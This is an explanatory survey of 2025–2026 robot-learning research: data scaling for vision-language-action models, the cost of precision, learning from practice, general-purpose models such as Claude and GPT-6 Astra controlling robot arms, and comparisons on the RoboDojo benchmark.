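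A language model can get around the delay by writing a program that acts quickly on its behalf. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote separate tools for a maze game with moving guards, including one to find routes and one to predict the guards' patrols. *Schema* (2026) uses a related approach, in which an agent infers the rules of an unfamiliar game as a program. This is tool use in the sense introduced for robots, and it works well when a short program can describe the rules exactly. A wet plate in a gripper is harder to describe, so a controller written this way would have the same problems as simulators.

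Cost is another obstacle to using such models to control a robot's every movement. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers the equivalent of $12.78 per game they attempted, before small bonuses. AI prices may fall quickly, but a household robot makes far more decisions than a player in a puzzle game.

### Whether pretraining plus RL is enough

Researchers disagree about how far combining pretraining and RL can go. Guo and colleagues, who are optimistic, argue that pretrained models already have great potential for complex reasoning, and that realizing it depends mainly on hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation. They expect machines trained this way to surpass people at tasks that a program can check well, but are much less sure about other tasks.

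David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI is approaching the limits of what it can learn from human data. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, over months or years, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world instead of people's opinions of an answer. For instance, an agent that helps someone get fit could learn from the person's heart rate and sleep.

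Both views rely on RL to go beyond human examples. They disagree mainly about how much further progress can come from a model that learns most of what it knows before release. Astra's success in unfamiliar games favours the optimists about the current method, because it adapted quickly without months of continuous learning. However, the games are too short to test whether an agent keeps improving at a job over a year, which is the ability Silver and Sutton think is missing.

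Robots would gain such experience far more slowly than software. If each attempt took three minutes, one robot would need 30 years to load a dishwasher as many times as R1-Zero wrote answers in training.

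## Robots trained on far more data and by practice, 2025–2026

A robot can't make five million practice attempts, so it has to learn most of a skill by imitation before practice becomes worthwhile. By 2026, developers had enough robot data to test how well imitation worked at large scale. Success rates kept rising as they added data, much as language models had improved. But halving the failures took several times as much data, and far more when a task needed precision. Developers also had robots learn from their own attempts and then trained a single model on what those robots had learned.

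### Recording people instead of robots

Teleoperation requires a robot for every person recording data. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-VLA, a model from the company Robbyant trained on about 20,000 hours of teleoperation data from nine kinds of two-armed robot. Operators controlled some robots with virtual-reality equipment and others by moving a matching pair of mechanical arms.

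The electronics company Xiaomi collected five times as much data without using robots. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a VLA pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings of people doing tasks with handheld grippers in homes, offices, factories and outdoor spaces. Cameras record the scene, and the equipment tracks how the gripper moves. Xiaomi's researchers describe each movement relative to the gripper's current position and angle, so moving 5 cm forward produces the same numbers whether a person or a robot arm does it. Ordinary control software can then calculate the joint angles a particular robot needs.

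The recordings still differ from robot data because a person can reach places that a robot's arm can't. Xiaomi therefore added a second stage of training with about 10,000 hours of data, mostly from its own robots. The two stages resemble a language model's pretraining and its later training to respond to users.

Other companies use gloves and wrist sensors, which capture finger movements that a two-fingered gripper can't make. First-person video is easier to collect, but it doesn't record force, a weakness Brooks criticised.

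A large company can afford to collect 100,000 hours of recordings. At the $12 per usable hour that Maniformer pays its contributors, this would cost $1.2 million, excluding equipment and processing. Labelling could have been a bigger obstacle, since one person watching the recordings at normal speed for 2,000 hours a year would need 50 years. Xiaomi instead used a vision-language model to describe how the gripper and objects changed in each short clip, which took about two weeks.

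Developers also discard some recordings. For each test task, Wu and colleagues collected 150 demonstrations and kept the best 130, judged by completion, smoothness and whether the operator followed the rules. This gives the model cleaner examples to copy, but it may also remove examples of recovering from mistakes, which the model needs when its errors start to compound.

### What 20,000 hours achieved

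Wu and colleagues trained versions of LingBot-VLA on 3,000 to 20,000 hours of data and compared them on 25 tasks. Success rates rose throughout this range, with no sign of levelling off, and the trend was similar on three robots.

The final model was still poor at most tasks. The full test covered 100 tasks on four kinds of robot, with 15 attempts at each task on each robot and a three-minute limit per attempt. After further training on the 130 demonstrations per task, LingBot-VLA succeeded in only 16.9% of attempts. The best competitor, π0.5, succeeded in 13.0%. Success rates varied widely between tasks. On one robot, LingBot-VLA succeeded in all 15 attempts at one task and failed every attempt at dozens of others.

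Xiaomi's experiment was more informative about the value of data. Its researchers trained copies of the same pretrained vision-language model on different amounts of handheld-gripper data, then trained every copy on the same robot data. They tested the copies on storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The robot data included these tasks, but not the rooms or the particular objects in the test.

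| Handheld-gripper data | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 74% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% | 47% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% | 31% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% | 25% |

The rise from 26% to 75% is strong evidence for method transfer because the versions differed only in how much human movement they had imitated. The version that had imitated none had the same web knowledge as the others but failed every attempt at the shoe task. The version that had imitated the most succeeded 75% of the time.

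Each doubling of the data cut the failure rate by about 19%, both between 2,500 and 10,000 hours and between 10,000 and 20,000 hours. The last doubling added only 6 percentage points to the success rate because there were fewer failures left to remove. This steady proportional improvement is how a power law behaves, and language models' losses follow power laws too.

At that rate, halving the failures takes about ten times as much data. Extending the trend to 100,000 hours gives a failure rate of about 15%, and reaching 1% would take roughly 800 million hours, close to Goldberg's 100,000 years. An extrapolation this long from three results on four tasks could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but it suggests that collecting more recordings of the same kind would be an expensive way to make a robot reliable.

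The researchers tested this trend only up to about 20,000 of Xiaomi's headline 100,000 hours because they lacked the computing budget to go further. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about what the other 80,000 hours contributed.

Larger models also did better. With 20,000 hours of data, success rose from 61% for the smallest model, with about 2 billion parameters, to 75% at 5 billion and 79% at 10 billion.

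Pretraining on movement also made new tasks easier to learn. Xiaomi collected 144 hours of demonstrations for four tasks that its own robot data hadn't included, such as refilling a printer with paper. After training on 36 of those hours, its model succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 40% for π0.5, with ten attempts per task. Combining skills without demonstrations was harder. On RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark, Xiaomi's model succeeded 80.2% of the time at single skills it had trained on, but 32.1% of the time at new tasks that required several skills in sequence.

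### A far larger model with the same robot data

Robot developers could also keep the same data and start from a better vision-language model. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ScaleVLA* with a DeepSeek model of 552 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as π0 has. They froze the model and trained only a separate network that turns the model's internal representation of the images and instruction into movements. They then repeated this with smaller vision-language models, using the same demonstrations and the same design for the movement network.

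This is close to the clean test of knowledge transfer described at the start, in which two controllers train on the same robot data. The table gives success rates on one set of simulated tabletop tasks.

| Demonstrations per task | 2 billion parameters | 32 billion | 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.4% | 61.2% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| 25 | 85.2% | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 50 | 85.6% | 95.2% | 95.4% |

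With ten demonstrations, the largest model did slightly better than the smallest did with 50. The advantage shrank as the robots got more data, and with 50 demonstrations the 32-billion-parameter model did as well as the largest. On this test, general knowledge mostly reduced the number of demonstrations the robots needed. In simulated kitchens, however, the largest model's lead over the others grew from about 5 percentage points with 30 demonstrations to about 9 with 100.

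Size may not explain the whole improvement. The DeepSeek model also differs in design and training, and it received more than twice as many input tokens per observation as the smaller models. When Yu and colleagues changed the objects or surroundings in the simulated tasks, the DeepSeek version averaged 45.1%. The smaller ones ranged from 22.8% to 31.3%, and those with 32 billion parameters did no better than one with 8 billion.

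The researchers then had a real two-armed robot pick up a phone charger, pass it from one gripper to the other and plug it in. The 552-billion-parameter version succeeded in nine of ten attempts and the 2-billion-parameter version in four. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. A version built on π0.5's vision-language model, which is far smaller but had already been trained on robot data, succeeded eight times. This suggests that robot data can replace much of the benefit of a larger model.

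In this test, every failure happened while the robot was inserting the plug. This complicates the earlier finding that web data helps robots recognise things but not move. A frozen vision-language model has no training in touch, so a likely explanation is that it represents the plug's position and angle more accurately. Better vision could then improve a movement without any new information about forces.

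Speed was less of a problem than it had been for RT-2. The large model took a median of 384 milliseconds to deliver each chunk of movement to the robot, compared with 311 for the smallest one. It still plugged in the charger sooner, in a median of 114 seconds compared with 147, because it spent less time aligning the plug. But it needed four high-end AI chips, and 114 seconds is slow for this task.

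### The price of precision

Some of the most useful manual work leaves little room for error. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much data imitation needs as the tolerance gets tighter. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to put a square peg into a square hole. The researchers varied the clearance from 10 mm down to 4 mm and trained policies on different numbers of demonstrations.

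At each clearance, the failure rate followed a power law:

log(failure rate) = a × log(N) + b

where N is the number of demonstrations, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Since a is negative, more demonstrations mean fewer failures. If the number of demonstrations is multiplied by k, the failure rate is multiplied by k^a. Halving the failures therefore requires k^a = ½, or

k = 2^(1/|a|)

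For the 4 mm clearance, a is −0.19, so k is 2^5.26, or about 38.

| Clearance | a | Data needed to halve the failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | −0.72 | 2.6 times as much |
| 7 mm | −0.58 | 3.3 times |
| 6 mm | −0.49 | 4.1 times |
| 5 mm | −0.35 | 7.2 times |
| 4 mm | −0.19 | 38 times |

Cutting the failure rate from 40% to 10% means halving it twice, which would take about 7 times as much data at 10 mm and nearly 1,500 times as much at 4 mm. The 4 mm figure is very sensitive to the fitted value of a. Each halving would take 16 times as much data if a were −0.25 instead of −0.19, and 102 times as much if a were −0.15.

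Xu and colleagues also propose a formula for the demonstrations needed to reach a given success rate:

log(N) = m ÷ (P − c) + n

where P is the clearance, m and n are fitted constants, and c is the finest precision that the whole system can reach. As P approaches c, the required data grows without limit. In the main peg experiment, c was 2.35 mm.

The limit depended heavily on things other than the amount of data. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it to 3.85 mm, and changing how the demonstrator behaved lowered it to 1.27 mm. The original demonstrator, a computer program, carefully realigned the peg twice before inserting it and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. A second program inserted the peg directly and succeeded only about half the time, yet its successful attempts made better training data. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the careful program taking different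 actions in situations that looked the same to the policy.

A robot needs examples of recovering from mistakes, but human demonstrations full of small corrections can be harder to copy accurately.

All of these experiments were simulated, used only behaviour cloning, and had a single training run for each combination of clearance and data. The 2.35 mm limit is also specific to one system. Yu and colleagues' robot plugged in a charger, which presumably requires finer alignment, in nine of ten attempts after training that included extra recordings of the insertion.

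The curse of precision helps explain why robots can look skilled at tidying long before they can do fine assembly. Tidying tolerates imprecision, since a sock can land anywhere in a laundry basket. Language models may have benefited from similar tolerance, because many words can acceptably continue a sentence.

### Learning from practice and corrections

Practice is an obvious way to improve a robot that already succeeds some of the time. But the method that trained DeepSeek's R1-Zero doesn't carry over easily to a VLA like π0, because it requires calculating how likely the model was to produce each answer. π0 uses flow matching, which generates smooth movements but doesn't provide an exact probability for them.

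Physical Intelligence's solution, described in *π*0.6* (2025), is RECAP, which stands for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". It turns most of RL into imitation with labels:

1. Engineers train a VLA on demonstrations of many tasks. They also train a value function, a network that estimates how well an attempt is likely to turn out from the current situation.
2. The robot attempts a task, and a person can step in to correct it when it goes wrong.
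3. The program calculates an advantage for the robot's actions, which measures whether they led to a better result than the value function expected. It reduces this number to a yes-or-no label by comparing it with a threshold.
4. The VLA trains on the demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and the corrections, with the label as an extra input.
5. When the robot goes to work, the software sets the label to "yes", which asks the model for the kind of movement that turned out better than expected.

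Suppose a robot making coffee drops a cup on its first try and grips it firmly on its second. Behaviour cloning would copy both attempts equally. If labels mark which attempt was better, the model can learn what both kinds of grip look like and produce only the better one.

The corrections serve the same purpose as the demonstrator's answers in DAgger but take less work, because the person only has to take over when something goes wrong.

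Engineers can also exaggerate the difference between "yes" and "no" movements while the robot is working. *π\*0.6* warns that exaggerating it too much pushes movements to their extremes and makes the robot move aggressively.

Physical Intelligence used RECAP to train separate specialist models to make espresso, build cardboard boxes and fold laundry. The approach suits skills that a robot can repeat many times, but people still have to supervise the robot and reset the task.

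### One model matches the specialists

Training a specialist model for every household chore would be impractical. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7, a single model of about 5 billion parameters that Physical Intelligence presented in April 2026, matched the RECAP specialists on all three jobs. It also completed more successful attempts per hour than they did at folding laundry and building boxes. The company ran these tests itself, on tasks in π0.7's training data.

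π0.7 learned partly from recordings of the specialists, as Gato had learned from game-playing agents. Its developers also extended RECAP's idea of labelling good and bad behaviour. Each recording in the training data can have labels for its duration, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot works, the software sets these labels to quality 5, no mistakes, and a duration close to that of the fastest recordings of the task.

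Developers could therefore keep data they would otherwise have rejected. In one experiment, Ai and colleagues ranked their laundry recordings by speed and quality, then trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%. Adding worse recordings could make the robot worse when the data had no labels, but with labels the robot kept improving even as the average quality of the data fell.

Practice also helped. When the researchers trained π0.7 without recordings of earlier models at work, including those from RL, it did significantly worse on all the specialists' tasks. Successes per hour fell most clearly, which suggests that robots' own attempts taught the model to work faster as well as to avoid failure.

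For π0.7, as for RT-1, the variety of the training data mattered more than the quantity. Removing the 20% of the data with the most varied tasks made π0.7 much worse at new tasks, while removing a random 20% had much less effect.

π0.7 was also better than its predecessors at following instructions that contradicted its training. In the recordings, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to do the reverse, earlier models tended to ignore the instruction and repeat what they had seen. π0.7 could usually be persuaded to throw away the dishes.

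### Folding shirts with an unfamiliar arm

In the most impressive result, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded a shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms in 80% of attempts. The company had no recordings of these arms folding laundry, though it had many of smaller robots doing so.

For comparison, the company asked ten of its most experienced operators to do the same job by teleoperation. They averaged 375 hours of practice controlling robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. On a measure that gives credit for partly finished attempts, they scored 90.9% and π0.7 scored 85.6%.

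π0.7 gripped the cloth differently from the smaller robots. Their operators usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, whereas π0.7 gripped it from directly above, which suited the larger arms better. The model did best when a separate image generator, pretrained on web data, drew what the scene should look like a few seconds later. These pictures gave the robot a visual target for the cloth and the grippers.

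This is good evidence that skills can carry over between robots. If the result holds for other tasks, it would make data much more valuable, because a company could record demonstrations on cheap, light arms and use them on expensive ones. But the 80% figure comes from people's first attempts with unfamiliar equipment, and they would probably have improved with an afternoon's practice.

### Was the air-fryer task new?

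Ai and colleagues also tested whether π0.7 could combine its skills to do something new. They asked a robot to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which they had deliberately collected no data. The model couldn't do this from a single instruction, but it succeeded when a person coached it through each step, with instructions such as "open the air fryer".

The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a second model to give the instructions. The robot did about as well with this model as it had with a human coach. Nobody had to teleoperate the robot, so a customer might one day teach a robot a chore by talking to it.

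Accounts differ on how much the robot had worked out for itself. Physical Intelligence found two recordings in its training data of a robot closing an air fryer, and some others from a public dataset that used a different arm. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the public recordings the arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. This is very similar to putting in a sweet potato. The company calls those recordings "quite different" from what its own robot did.

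Both descriptions seem fair. The robot had a different body and handled a different object, so it couldn't have succeeded by repeating recorded commands. But the training data showed the main steps in the right order, so the test is weak evidence that the model can work out how to use an unfamiliar machine.

Ai and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell which tasks are really new when a dataset is this large and varied. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar pieces, and that where the pieces came from makes little practical difference. The Decoder notes that people have argued for years about whether language models solve new problems or recall similar ones.

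Whether a robot only remixes recorded skills matters more for forecasts than for customers. Such a robot will get better at chores similar to those in its data, and a bigger dataset will cover more chores. It will still get stuck on a machine that works unlike anything it has seen. Ai and colleagues report that their model, π0.7, often succeeded more than 90% of the time at tasks in its training data, but only 60–80% of the time at new tasks or with new combinations of task and robot.

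### How 99% and 55% can both be true

Generalist reports that its GEN-1 model succeeded 99% of the time on selected tasks after about an hour of robot data. WALL-OSS-1.0, another robot model, reportedly had a success rate of 55.1% on 312 tasks that evaluators chose, without any training examples of those tasks (zero-shot).

These results don't conflict, and they don't show that GEN-1 is the better model. A company that selects its own tasks can choose ones that suit its robot's hands and training data, and leave out any that need fine alignment. An evaluator's list is more likely to include the kinds of task at which LingBot-VLA failed every time. An hour of data on the task itself also helps a great deal, because it includes the actual objects and examples of success with the robot's own arms.

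Task choice could matter more than the hour of data. Wu and colleagues gave LingBot-VLA 130 demonstrations of each of their 100 tasks, or just over an hour per task if each demonstration lasted 30 seconds (an illustrative figure), and it still averaged 16.9%. GEN-1 may well be a much better model, but the two were tested on different tasks, so the results don't show how much better.

Results for π0.5 show how much a test can affect a score. The table lists the success rates that Wu and colleagues and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* report for π0.5.

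| Test | π0.5's success rate |
|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0, simulated, uncluttered scenes | 82.7% |
| RoboCasa, simulated kitchen tasks | 62.1% |
| Xiaomi's four real tasks, after 36 hours of demonstrations | 40% |
| Wu and colleagues' 100 real tasks | 13.0% |
| RoboDojo, simulated | 6.9% |
| RoboCasa365, new combinations of skills | 1.2% |

For the same reason, WALL-OSS-1.0's 55.1% can't be compared with the 3.9% an earlier WALL-OSS scored on Wu and colleagues' tasks. The newer model may be much better, or its tasks may have been much easier.

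A factory can pick one job, record an hour of it and keep the surroundings the same, so GEN-1's result is close to what a factory manager needs to know. A household robot has to deal with whatever is in the kitchen that day. A 55% success rate on tasks someone else chose is a better guide to how it would perform there than 99% on tasks the developer chose, although a robot that fails almost half the time would be useless in most homes.

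## General-purpose models control robots directly, 2025–2026

The robot controllers described so far all trained on robot data. By November 2026, a general-purpose model could also control a robot arm with no demonstrations of the task, and it succeeded more often than leading VLAs at many tabletop jobs. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 completed 104 of 108 attempts on a real arm, while π0.5 completed 30. But Opus 5.5 was several times slower, because the robot has to wait for the model's output.

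### Early ways of using a language model

Google's SayCan (2022) used a language model to choose among skills that a robot already had. It scored each skill by multiplying the language model's estimate that the skill would help with the instruction by a second network's estimate that the robot could carry it out from its current position. Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is within reach. To use invented figures, the language model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "go to the counter" 0.3, while the second network gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the counter first.

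Bagherieh and his co-authors at Apple point out that such a system can do only what its list of skills allows. In another early approach, the language model wrote a complete control program before the robot started. The program could respond to what the cameras showed, but the model couldn't change its strategy during the task.

In Eureka (2023), a paper from Nvidia and several universities, GPT-4 wrote the code for a reward function, RL used it to train a simulated robot, and GPT-4 then revised the function based on the results. One result was a simulated hand that could spin a pen.

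### How a general model picks up a mug

Newer systems keep the general model in charge throughout the task. Apple's harness, AMP1, works like this:

1. The model receives an instruction, such as "put the mug on the shelf", a description of the robot, and a set of functions it can call from Python code.
2. It writes code to fetch camera images and work out where the mug is.
3. It writes a trajectory, which is a list of positions and angles for the gripper, with a time for each and commands to open or close it.
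4. The harness rejects the trajectory if the arm can't reach a position or would have to move too fast. Otherwise, the robot's own control software moves the joints. Avoiding collisions is up to the model.
5. The model checks new images and the arm's measured position. If the gripper missed, it looks for the cause and writes another trajectory.

The second step is mostly geometry. If the mug appears x pixels to the right of the image's centre, and a depth camera measures its distance as Z, then its sideways position is

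X = xZ ÷ f

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 600, a mug 120 pixels to the right and 50 cm away is 120 × 50 ÷ 600 = 10 cm to the right. When the researchers removed the depth data, Opus 5.5 found the same point in two camera views and calculated the distance from those. When they also removed the cameras' calibration, it moved the wrist camera to known positions and worked out the calibration for itself.

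Computer-vision textbooks explain these methods, and the model presumably learned them from text and code. This is knowledge transfer in an unusually direct form.

AMP1 supplies no routines for grasping or pushing, so the model has to devise its own. In one attempt, it had to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl was upside down on a bin and too wide to grip. The model slid the plate up against the bin and pushed the bowl off the bin and onto the plate. In another, something blocked the arm as it placed an object on a shelf. The model inferred that a second shelf was just out of view and changed its approach.

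### Project Fetch

Anthropic's first test of whether its models could help people use robots had a much simpler goal, which was to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. In August 2025, the company split eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1, while the other had only the internet. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

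Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude rejected the easiest connection method because of incorrect claims online, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. That team was faster at writing a program to steer the robot and at tracking its position. Neither team got the robot to retrieve the ball by itself.

Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, describe a second phase in which Opus 4.7 did the programming alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. For the four programming tasks that both human teams had completed, the times were:

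- **Team without Claude:** 361 minutes
- **Team with Claude:** 181 minutes
- **Opus 4.7 alone:** under 10 minutes, averaged over three trials

The model was again much faster on a fifth task, which only the team with Claude had finished. Over all five tasks, the model took 12 minutes and the team took 264, making the model about 20 times faster than the fastest people. Ten months earlier, Opus 4.1 alone had got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

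This is better evidence about programming than about movement, because the tasks were things like reading a sensor and detecting a ball, and none required a new way of moving the robot's legs. Opus 4.7 could get the robot behind the ball but hit it with too little control to bring it back. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed the full retrieval, and Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current Claude models could too, given more time and supporting software. The human times come from two teams on one day, so they are only a rough basis for comparison.

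Hobbyists have started to use general models in a similar way. *Getting out of the way* (Bercik, 2026) describes setting up a $415 robot arm and a $50 webcam with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Astra. Bercik had 25 years of experience with software but none with robots. Much of the early work went into code that cut the power when a motor was overloaded.

### Why the controls matter so much

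In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several general models different kinds of control over simulated robots and a real robot dog. These ranged from setting the force of each motor to giving instructions to a policy that could already walk or handle objects.

Models mostly failed when they controlled the motors directly. Keeping a legged robot balanced would take about 83 commands per second, but the models could issue only 0.2 to 0.4, even without reasoning first, which is at least 200 times too slow. The researchers paused the simulator between commands so that the models wouldn't fail simply because of this delay. Even so, no model got a humanoid up from the floor by any of the methods tried.

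A fixed arm is easier to control than a robot that can fall over. Even so, when models chose each movement of the gripper from images and force readings, the best one, Claude Mythos Preview, completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. Models did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model (VLA), but the pair did worse overall than the VLA alone because the supervisor sometimes overruled good movements. The best supervisors did help with tasks that the VLA couldn't do alone.

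Four months later, Apple reported success rates above 80% with newer models. Better models explain some of the improvement, but the controls probably explain a lot of it too. Opus 4.5, which is older than Mythos Preview, succeeded 35.2% of the time with AMP1 on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks. With AMP1, a model can calculate an object's position in code and command a whole trajectory. In Anthropic's test, it had to judge positions by eye and command one movement at a time. The tasks also differed, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

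### Apple's tests on a real arm

On RoboLab-120, AMP1 succeeded 85.6% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 82.8% with Opus 5.5. The best policy trained on robot data had reached 51.0%. The researchers then compared Opus 5.5 with π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action, both trained for robot control, on 12 tasks using a real arm, with nine attempts at each task.

| | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | Opus 5.5 with AMP1 |
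|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 108 attempts | 30 | 49 | 104 |
| Average time per success | 62 seconds | 44 seconds | 280 seconds |
| Time to put a cube and a banana in a bowl | 26 seconds | 30 seconds | 182 seconds |

The last row is the fairest comparison of speed, because all three models succeeded in every attempt at that task. Opus 5.5 took 182 seconds, six to seven times as long as the others. The arm moved for 44 of those seconds, and the model reasoned for the rest.

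The comparison of success rates gave Opus 5.5 an advantage. When the arm hit something and stopped, AMP1 could clear the error and continue, but for the other two models the attempt ended. Without this advantage, Opus 5.5 succeeded 94 times and failed 14 times, compared with 59 failures for FLUX and 78 for π0.5. It therefore failed about a quarter as often as FLUX. Apple's headline figure, which includes the advantage, is a fifteenth as often.

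AMP1 also used depth measurements, which VLAs typically lack, but Opus 5.5 still scored 75.8% on RoboLab-120 with ordinary colour images and no calibration.

The choice of tasks is a bigger reservation. Apple's researchers designed them, and several depend on understanding an instruction, such as putting all the tools except the hammer in a bin. π0.5 and FLUX sometimes picked up the hammer. FLUX and Opus 5.5 both succeeded every time at the simpler task of putting a Rubik's cube to the left of a bowl. None of the 12 tasks involved folding cloth or fitting parts together tightly, and almost everything on the table stayed still while the model computed its next action. AMP1 can't change a trajectory once the arm has started it, so a glass that began to slip would probably fall before the model's next turn. The results therefore don't show that a general model could replace π0.7 at folding shirts.

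### How much depends on the harness

Bagherieh and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters far more than any change to the harness. That seems right for most of the changes they made to AMP1, but a completely different harness can matter just as much. Astranomy, an agent that other researchers built around GPT-6 Astra, asks the model for one small movement at a time and doesn't let it run code. It scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120 with GPT-6 Astra, but 25.3% when its developers ran it with Opus 5.5 on 30 of the tasks. Opus 5.5 scored 84.7% on the same 30 tasks with AMP1.

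More help from the harness can make a strong model perform worse. Apple's researchers added routines that plan and carry out a grasp for the model. These raised the weakest model's success rate by 17.6 percentage points but lowered the rates of the four strongest by up to 7.5 points. This is probably because a routine returns only whether the grasp worked, so a strong model can't see what went wrong and fix it.

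Raising the effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons, also improved results. Going from low to high added 14.6 points for Opus 5.5 but only 2.3 for Gemini 4 Argon, which already succeeded most of the time at the low setting.

### RoboDojo and the score for Fable 5.2

The most widely discussed result of November 2026 came from *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a harder test with 42 tasks for a pair of simulated arms, such as inserting tubes into narrow holes or remembering which object went past on a conveyor belt. It includes 100 demonstrations for each of 34 tasks. The other eight test whether a robot can apply familiar skills to goals that are absent from the demonstrations.

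RoboDojo reports a success rate for each policy, which counts only finished tasks, and a score, which gives credit for partial progress. In July 2026, the best of 30 specialist policies had a success rate of 8.80% and a score of 13.07. Expert human operators, who controlled the simulated arms with virtual-reality equipment, had a success rate of 76.03% and a score of 80.42. On the eight tasks without demonstrations, no policy succeeded more than 1.67% of the time.

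Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the first day of the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL). According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic reported a 64.9% success rate on RoboDojo at maximum effort. The table compares this with other success rates on the simulated tasks.

| System | When | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best specialist policy in the RoboDojo paper | July 2026 | 8.8% |
| Expert human operators | July 2026 | 76.0% |
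| Q0-Preview, top of the public leaderboard | 6 November 2026 | 68.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 9 November 2026 | 64.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with AMP1, no practice | November 2026 | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with AMP1, after practice | November 2026 | 84.1% |

Fable 5.2 did far better than the July policies, but the top scores on the leaderboard had also risen a lot in four months. When Anthropic made its announcement, the top entry was already slightly ahead of Fable 5.2.

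Opus 5.5's score rose from 26.4% to 84.1%, with the same weights, after it had practised the tasks and kept notes. The interpretation of Fable 5.2's 64.9% therefore depends on what the harness let it practise or remember.

Another uncertainty is whether Fable 5.2 trained on robot tasks. RoboDojo's demonstrations and main test layouts are public, so they could end up in a general model's training data. Ilie and colleagues wrote in June that Claude's progress with the robot dog didn't come from a concerted effort to improve its robotics skills, but that may not be true of a model released five months later. If Fable 5.2 did train on robot tasks, its score would still be impressive but would be weaker evidence that skill with text and images carries over to robots.

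RoboDojo's organisers check leaderboard entries on hidden layouts and, under the July rules, list a result as verified only if the developer releases the model's weights. Anthropic doesn't release its models' weights, so Fable 5.2 couldn't qualify. Apple's work comes closest to independent confirmation. It shows that another Claude model can do well on the same benchmark, but it doesn't replicate Fable 5.2's result.

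All of these results also come from simulation. RoboDojo has a separate set of 18 tasks on real robots, including plugging in a charger and hanging up mugs. In July, the best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of attempts, while experienced human operators controlling the same robots succeeded every time. By the teleoperation test suggested earlier, the robots' hands were good enough for those tasks, and the failures came from the software.

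### Practice without retraining

Apple's researchers had Opus 5.5 practise RoboDojo's tasks without adjusting the model. They gave it a folder that it could read at the start of every attempt. It practised each task up to 48 times on different layouts, and the only feedback was whether each attempt had succeeded. After every four attempts, it compared the recordings and saved anything useful to the folder, usually as notes and Python code.

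In one task, the model had to take a mahjong tile from a stack and stand it at the end of a row. Nobody had told it that the tile also had to be the right way up. After one attempt failed and another succeeded, it enlarged the final images, found that the symbol was upside down in the failed attempt, and recorded which end of the tile was the top. Its success rate on new layouts rose from 10% to 100%.

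The 84.1% is somewhat inflated because the researchers ran the whole practice process five times for each task and used the notes from the most successful run, which could mean up to 240 attempts per task. In a more realistic test for a household robot, the model tried each of the 42 tasks once, in random order, and kept only general lessons. This raised its success rate from 26.4% to 57.6%. After the first ten tasks, its success rate on the last twelve, which it had not yet seen, had already risen from 24% to 47%.

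The model learned while working and applied what it learned to unfamiliar tasks, which is evidence against Patel's view that robots need a fundamentally better way of learning. However, the simulator reliably showed whether each attempt had worked and then reset the scene, advantages that a robot in a home would lack.

Notes are also easy to share. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, succeeded 19.8% of the time with notes from its own practice and 42.7% with notes written by Opus 5.5.

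### OpenAI's robotics team and the argument at CoRL

In November 2026, OpenAI dissolved its robotics team for the second time. It had closed the first team in 2020, when it lacked data, and formed another in 2024. OpenAI confirmed the change to Fortune and described it as a way to speed up its robotics work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026). The researchers joined the main research team, and the applied and hardware groups moved to the product organisation under Greg Brockman.

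An OpenAI spokeswoman said that at the start of the year the researchers had thought the best route was through models like Sora, the company's video generator, which has to represent how the physical world works. They changed their minds when general models, including Astra, proved directly useful for robotics. The company also had financial reasons to reorganise, as it was preparing for a possible stock-market listing. Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to drop "side quests". OpenAI hadn't given up on hardware, since Altman reportedly still hoped to show a humanoid robot in 2027.

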